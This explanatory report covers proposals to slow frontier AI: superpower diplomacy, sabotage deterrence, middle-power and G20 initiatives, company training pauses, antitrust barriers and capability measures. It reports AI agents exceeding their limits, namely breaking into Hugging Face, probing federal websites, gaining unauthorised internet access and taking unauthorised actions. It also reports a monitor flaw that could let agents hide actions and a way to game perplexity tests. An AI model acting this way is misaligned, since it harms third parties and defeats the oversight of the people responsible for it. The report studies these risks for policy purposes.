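The draft may also be going out of date. It was meant to have states stop before anyone trained AI that could do much of the work of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic judged in November 2026 that it had reached its own threshold for automated research. If it was right, rules that mainly restrict training may already be too narrow.

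Under the ability test, neither the United States nor China could change the outcome alone, but together they probably could. Each government can make decisions, they could set up a joint council, and both could survive a halt in frontier AI, though their technology companies would lose a great deal. An American president would need two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a formal treaty, and a ban on research might face a free speech challenge. Neither obstacle stops the two governments from negotiating. Scher and colleagues say that political will is missing.

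### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump spoke against international cooperation on AI in September 2026. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). After a three-day summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he said he would rather not work with China on the technology while America was far ahead, and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

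In Katja Grace's game, Trump would be the confident player, and the belief that America is far ahead makes restraint even less attractive. A campaigner would have to change his view of the danger before an assurance about China could help.

Xi sounded more cooperative. Beside Trump at the White House, he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. But this principle sets no limit that anyone could check. China has put effort into its own coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promises developing countries a share in AI. China also wants the United States to loosen its controls on chip exports, whereas MIRI's draft depends on close control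 of where chips go.

American officials have been more flexible than their president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in the week of the summit and said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry described the talks as their first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

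A notification channel would give the two governments practice in sharing awkward information, which any agreement with inspections would require, though it would not restrain anyone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify them. A staged version of MIRI's draft also begins with measures to build confidence.

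### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of restraint that doesn't require a treaty. They argue that if a state's rival were close to building superintelligence, the state would have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, because the rival could either lose control of the system, which would endanger the state's survival, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A rival that expects its project to be disabled has a reason not to attempt it.

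Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

The threat works only if a state expects its rivals to find and stop its project. Suppose the state would gain 100 from finishing and lose 20 if someone wrecked the work. If *q* is its chance of finishing undisturbed, it expects to gain 100*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 120*q* − 20, which is positive whenever *q* is above one in six. To deter the state, its rivals would have to convince it that they had at least a five in six chance of stopping the project. That is difficult, because satellites can spot a missile launch but not a research team that has found a better way to train its models.

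*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence, unlike a race, could slow both sides, but objects that it risks military escalation. If developers made their projects highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Some protections against model theft would also keep out saboteurs, so better security could make this form of deterrence more dangerous.

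Each superpower can decide on its own to use sabotage, which is the main attraction of the plan. But an attack would usually only delay a project, so the attacker would have to keep watching and be ready to strike again. Bombing data centres would raise the same legal problem as the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed, and could lead to war between nuclear powers. The two sides would also need to know in advance which projects would provoke an attack. They could settle this by agreeing on a limit, so deterrence might work better alongside a treaty than in place of one.

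Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. In September 2026 Trump was boasting of a large American lead while Xi visited Washington. There may have been sabotage that the public does not know about. If there was none, either China did not think the lead was as large or as dangerous as the theory requires, or deterrence was not working as the three expected.

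### Middle powers on their own

Other countries could act without waiting for the United States or China. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, including Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The next day, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) reported support from 21 countries, with the United States and China absent. The leaders called for compulsory safety tests, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

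Together, all countries other than the United States and China have about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so they can do little by restraining their own developers. They have more influence as customers. A group of rich countries could ban the sale of models that had not passed its tests, as the EU's AI Act partly does, and developers might then apply the same safeguards everywhere to avoid making two versions. But a sales ban would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, possibly to automate AI research.

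Some of these countries also supply things that frontier developers need. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling or servicing its most advanced machines, which would slow the production of new chips but leave existing ones running. Some campaigners want middle powers to sign a pact banning superintelligence, with trade penalties for any country that pursues it, including the superpowers.

Each middle power can legally decide for itself to restrict some of its own trade. But twenty small and medium-sized economies might be unable to afford a trade war with both superpowers, and many of the European ones rely on the United States for defence. The Netherlands backed the September call three months after joining the American-led Pax Silica, so it would risk a valuable partnership by using ASML against American companies. A coalition that included the whole EU, Japan and South Korea would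 have a better chance. As reported, the September call did not threaten to withhold anything.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain hopes to bring the superpowers into an agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that both belong to. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" that could use its 2027 G20 presidency to arrange a global deal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reports Burnham's view that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions.

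On 30 November Burnham named the deal the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

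Governments could check whether developers report incidents and admit outside experts, but it would be much harder to show that an AI "does what we want". None of the four guardrails sets a limit on development. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The news site Politico compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). The G20 could not pass laws either, but in 2009 its members agreed to regulate banks more strictly, and their national authorities then wrote the rules. By the time they agreed, however, banks had failed and every large economy was suffering. Burnham needs governments to act before a comparable disaster, and the most important of them calls the danger a hoax. Enikos also lists China's ambitions, warnings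 from technology companies and divisions within the British government among the obstacles.

Britain could do more on its own. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. A British law would have little effect on OpenAI's work in California, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament can already require safety tests there, and Burnham could then ask other countries to adopt rules that Britain had tried. Google might move some of the work abroad, but Britain could bear that loss.

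### When "the international community" can act

Burnham says that "nations" must come together, and UN officials often appeal to the international community. Such a group can act as one only if it has a way to make decisions. All 193 UN member states could attend the Global Dialogue in Geneva, but the Dialogue cannot order them to do anything, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members and reports every year, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise its evidence.

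All UN member states must carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council ordered them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle also order every state to license large training runs. Nine of its 15 members would have to vote for this, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) could veto it. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected international control of AI. The next day, Amodei, Bengio and Sam Altman asked the Council for it.

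"The international community" can set a binding limit on frontier AI only if the United States and China consent. Until they do, the phrase describes nearly two hundred governments that want different things. A smaller group of states can act together by adopting its own procedure for making decisions, as the EU's members have, but those decisions bind only the states that join and those who want to trade with them.

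## Company pauses and calls for shared limits, August to December 2026

Between August and November 2026, while governments discussed limits on AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their training. No law required this, and neither company waited for the other to agree. Their pauses are the most direct evidence so far on whether one company can hold back alone. Both companies also asked for limits that would apply to everyone.

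### What stopped, and for how long

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. In *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks such as writing software and receives a reward signal when it succeeds. A company that "pauses training" may be stopping only one of these stages, and only for some of its models.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. It slowed work on Astra and told the White House it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

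Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause that was partly a response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had since stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs, safety tests, other research and product work continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

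OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Forlini also cites an expert estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July incident, but this does not cover the pause.

OpenAI paused again on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access that month. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and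 resumed on 1 October.

| Made public | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Some work on Astra | A significant part was still on hold on 18 August |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Temporarily |
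| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Six days |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. The company had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

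A pause in training does not stop a company from selling what it has already trained. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a different model four days after the September pause began, and that the company itself rated it "critical" for cybersecurity.

The August changes also made it easier for OpenAI to pause work in future. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff can therefore stop a single run without waiting for the board or for a debate about whether the whole company should slow down.

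### What the pauses say about acting alone

OpenAI was clearly able to pause for a few weeks. Its managers could make the decision, no law stopped them, and the company survived the pause. Whether the pause made a difference depends on which danger OpenAI was trying to reduce. The immediate danger was that its own agents would exceed their limits again, and OpenAI could lower that risk by stopping them, whatever its rivals did. A pause does much less to reduce the danger that the industry as a whole will build systems nobody can control, because other companies can carry on.

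OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against Holden Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. Forlini notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pause development of any model that reached the "Critical" level, and OpenAI did slow Astra when it thought the model might have reached that level. But the company was under heavy public pressure after the July incident, so the policy may not have been decisive. Two weeks, followed by six days, is also much shorter than the pause of several years that worried Karnofsky.

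He had also expected some companies close behind to treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But by 1 September Anthropic had halted some reinforcement learning too, though in response to its own models' unauthorised actions, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had said earlier it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

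In August the commentator M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But Siegler pointed out that no company had formally agreed to slow down. Drivers obey the flag because race officials can penalise them, and AI companies had no equivalent authority over them.

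Anthropic's later delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. A reader adds that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

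Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, the delay uses up almost half of that lead. He estimates the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of it. A company could keep its lead after one such delay, but would lose it after several in a row unless its rivals delayed as well.

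### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had already set out a plan for slowing the whole field in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. He wrote that two things had changed his mind about the speed of development. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the July incident at OpenAI had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take lasting control of computers across the internet.

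He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Studying them would have been like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could now make good use of extra time because they can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take long enough to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had, rather than halt training.

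| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get access much like an employee's. They check safety practices, report incidents and help to assess both models and the training process | Each company. Anthropic committed itself at once, and wants governments to require the same of its rivals |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier developers in democratic countries, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult |
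| Global coordination | An attempt to agree on limits with authoritarian states, and to check that they comply | The United States and other democratic governments |

Embedding evaluators is the only one of the three steps that Anthropic could take alone, and it does not slow anything down. The evaluators would let outsiders check whether a company is keeping to a limit, but the limits come from the other two steps, which need rivals and governments to take part. Amodei thought that slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic later chose a six-week delay for itself, which is 6% to 12% of that time.

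The evaluators could still help with the coordination problem if rival companies let them report what they saw. Their reports could provide the assurance that players need in the middle range of Katja Grace's game, but they would not help with a rival determined to go ahead.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Altman had taken a similar position in August, when he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed in July a standards body that would test frontier models from every company. Siegler notes that other AI leaders endorsed the proposal. Hassabis's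 plan overlaps with Amodei's second step, although a body that tests models does not necessarily limit how fast companies build them.

None of this praise was binding. A chief executive can welcome a proposal for common limits without restricting their own company, because the limits take effect only once everyone agrees to them.

### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks companies should not set their own pace. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that all three steps could be good ideas. But he argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise the plan as soon as it became inconvenient. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

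Karpf's most specific complaint is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that heavy fines back their authority. He also asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, where he says advertisements for entry-level jobs offer around $400,000. Evaluators would depend on the company if it paid them as much as its own staff, but if they earned a fifth of that, about $80,000, they would have a strong reason to apply for a job with the people they are checking.

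OpenAI's experience partly supports both men. Earlier in 2026 METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, were given inside access for a pilot review of its internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, a check that a bank supervisor could insist on.

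Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The essay calls on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and Anthropic had asked in June for a federal power to block dangerous releases. But Karpf also objects to companies designing the rules that will bind them. He prefers to use existing public powers, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

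### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei admitted that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging". The main obstacle is antitrust law, and the difficulty arises in stages.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the first step is to establish whether there was an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic ran little risk with their separate pauses because a company that decides for itself to stop training has made no agreement. Two companies may stop at the same time, as long as each decides independently.

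A company that publicly offers to stop if others do takes a legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for inviting a competitor to collude, even if no agreement follows. In 2010 the truck-rental company U-Haul settled charges that it had invited its rival Budget to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. An offer to pause for safety is very different from an offer to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it. This may be one reason companies speak of "the field" coordinating and rarely make each other specific offers.

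When companies agree to slow down, they harm customers by delaying the better products that competition would normally bring. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and many limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Nobody knows how a court would classify a joint pause in AI training, because no court has had to decide.

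Safety may be a weak defence even if the court weighs the effects. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional code that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers' society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, and a private group could not override that choice by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

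European law is more explicit. It forbids agreements that limit "technical development" unless they benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. A joint pause by AI companies would also be an agreement between competitors to develop something more slowly, although they would be holding back a technology they considered dangerous, while the carmakers held back one that protected the public.

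In the United States, companies that break the Sherman Act can face criminal fines, their managers can go to prison, and private parties can sue for three times their losses. A joint pause that cost customers $1 billion could therefore lead to damages of $3 billion. Agreements on when to build a model are the hardest to justify. The legal risk is lower for cooperation that leaves each company free to compete. Agreeing on how to test a model is usually defensible, and sharing information about security threats, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do, is fairly safe.

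### Designs for a lawful pause

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) had already examined how competition law might affect several proposed forms of cooperation, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a project close to building AGI. They found real tension with the law, but thought that companies could reduce much of it by designing the cooperation carefully.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work. The other developers learn of the result and pause similar work. Everyone studies the danger and prepares safeguards, and each developer resumes only when it meets a safety threshold. The scheme gives companies a reason to pause together, which separate voluntary policies do not.

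Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise a coordinated pause and considered antitrust law a serious obstacle. The third column of the table below applies the legal reasoning above to each version.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each developer | Low, if each really decides alone |
| Collective agreement | A joint promise to pause under set conditions | High, because competitors are agreeing to hold back |
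| Shared auditor | An agreement to pause if any model fails the same auditor's tests | Still significant, though the developers need less direct contact |
| Legal requirement | A law that obliges them to test and to pause | Low, because the government imposes the limit |

Companies came closest to voluntary shared limits in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a danger and paused training, and Anthropic stopped some similar training soon afterwards. But Anthropic acted because of its own incidents, and no rule required other companies to respond to OpenAI's discovery.

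Companies that want to agree on shared safety limits need permission from the government, which Congress could give by passing an antitrust exemption. The federal government has let competitors cooperate under supervision before. In 2020, for example, it used the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

The leading AI companies' call for an exemption has met with suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and set out a way to structure safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington. The suspicion is reasonable, because a general exemption could let today's leaders slow down together while keeping their prices high, and a limit on new models might be hardest on a smaller company that was about to catch up. Without an exemption, the companies can still pause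 separately, share information about threats and publish their safety methods. American courts also allow competitors to lobby together for a law that would restrict competition.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement and state whether it intends to sue. But that statement does not stop customers or state governments from suing, so it would only partly reassure companies planning a long joint pause. A narrow exemption might meet both concerns. It could cover only limits that a public agency had approved, expire after a fixed period, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers. The agency would then make the important decision, so the scheme would resemble an ordinary law.

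According to Condon, President Trump, asked about AI in late September, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. The voluntary White House accord that followed a few days later cannot suspend the Sherman Act, so it gives companies no antitrust protection if they agree with each other to slow down.

### Two plans on one day

On 30 November Amodei published a second part to his essay, and OpenAI replied within hours with a plan of its own. Both companies said the whole industry needed limits but asked different parties to impose them.

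Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But they don't say who would enforce the limits.

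Like the 2023 pause letter, their plan relies on labs that cannot decide as a group. It also gives nobody the authority to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and it depends on a collective agreement, which carries the greatest antitrust risk. It improves on the letter in one respect, because a leading developer is now publicly proposing limits on itself as well as its rivals.

In his second essay, Amodei asks for a federal power to block both the release of dangerous models and internal training. Anthropic's June proposal had focused on releases, so it would have left out models that a company uses only internally.

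He also proposes a mandatory waiting period to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system develops its successor without people taking part or understanding the process. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A regulator could extend the period. Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later ones more capable.

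The length of the wait matters. Suppose an automated system can build a new model in 30 days, and later in 10, but cannot start on the next model until the waiting period ends.

| Waiting period | New models a year if each takes 30 days to build | New models a year if each takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 36 |
| 14 days | 8 | 15 |
| 60 days | 4 | 5 |
| 90 days | 3 | 3 |

Building models three times as fast triples the number completed in a year if there is no waiting period, but does not change it if there is a 90-day wait. The rule therefore has little effect at today's slower pace but would have a large one if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Anthropic's 14-day wait would still let the number almost double, from 8 to 15.

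The calculation exaggerates the effect, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait. They might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" on its own. Embedded evaluators or inspectors with legal powers would have to check how each company was using its newest model.

Amodei addressed his request to Congress, which could carry it out. Congress has a procedure for making decisions, can bind every developer in the country, and would remove the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself. But it could not bind Chinese developers, and a president who opposes slowing down could veto the bill. Meanwhile, Anthropic can keep its 14-day rule without anyone's permission, though the rule slows the start of each new model.

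Many readers distrusted both companies. InfoQ quotes one who hoped Google would crush them, and another who accused them of wanting to become federally protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, China and open-source developers. Angry comments are poor evidence of a company's motives, but they do show a drawback of having companies propose their own limits, since even a rule that makes everyone safer can look like an attempt to hold competitors back.

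### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's plan needs a way to measure how capable a model is. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower number means better predictions.

Suppose a model reading a sentence assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, which here is 1 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that assigned each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

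Perplexity has some advantages as a measure for a shared limit. It is a single number that a developer can track during pretraining, long before deciding whether to release the model. Unlike a limit on computation, it reflects improvements from better methods as well as from more computing power. But to compare models, testers would have to adjust for the different sizes of the pieces into which models divide text, and they would need text that no developer had used in training.

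Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures for the measure and offered to work with OpenAI on it. He also gave a strong reason not to rely on computation instead. Better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even though some of them advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 uses that figure to define a frontier model, so a limit at the same level would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

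But Kaplan doubted that perplexity would work much better, because it is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. A developer could, for instance, adjust a model so that it gave every correct word half its previous probability and spread the rest over unlikely words. In the example above, its perplexity would double from 4 to 8, and the model would appear much weaker. The developer could then restore the original model after the test. A rival who saw only the published score would not notice, though an inspector with access to the training process might.

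The second weakness is harder to fix. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning. They could stop improving their models' predictions at the permitted level, then use the computing power they saved to train the models to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused this kind of training in the summer because their agents were exceeding their limits.
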